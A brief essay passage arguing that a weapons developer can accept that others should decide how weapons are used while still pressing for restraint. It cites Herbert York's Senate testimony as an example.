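A developer can agree with Torenberg about who should decide and still argue for restraint. Herbert York asked the Senate to stop two of the programmes he had once run, but he never claimed that scientists should control the American arsenal.
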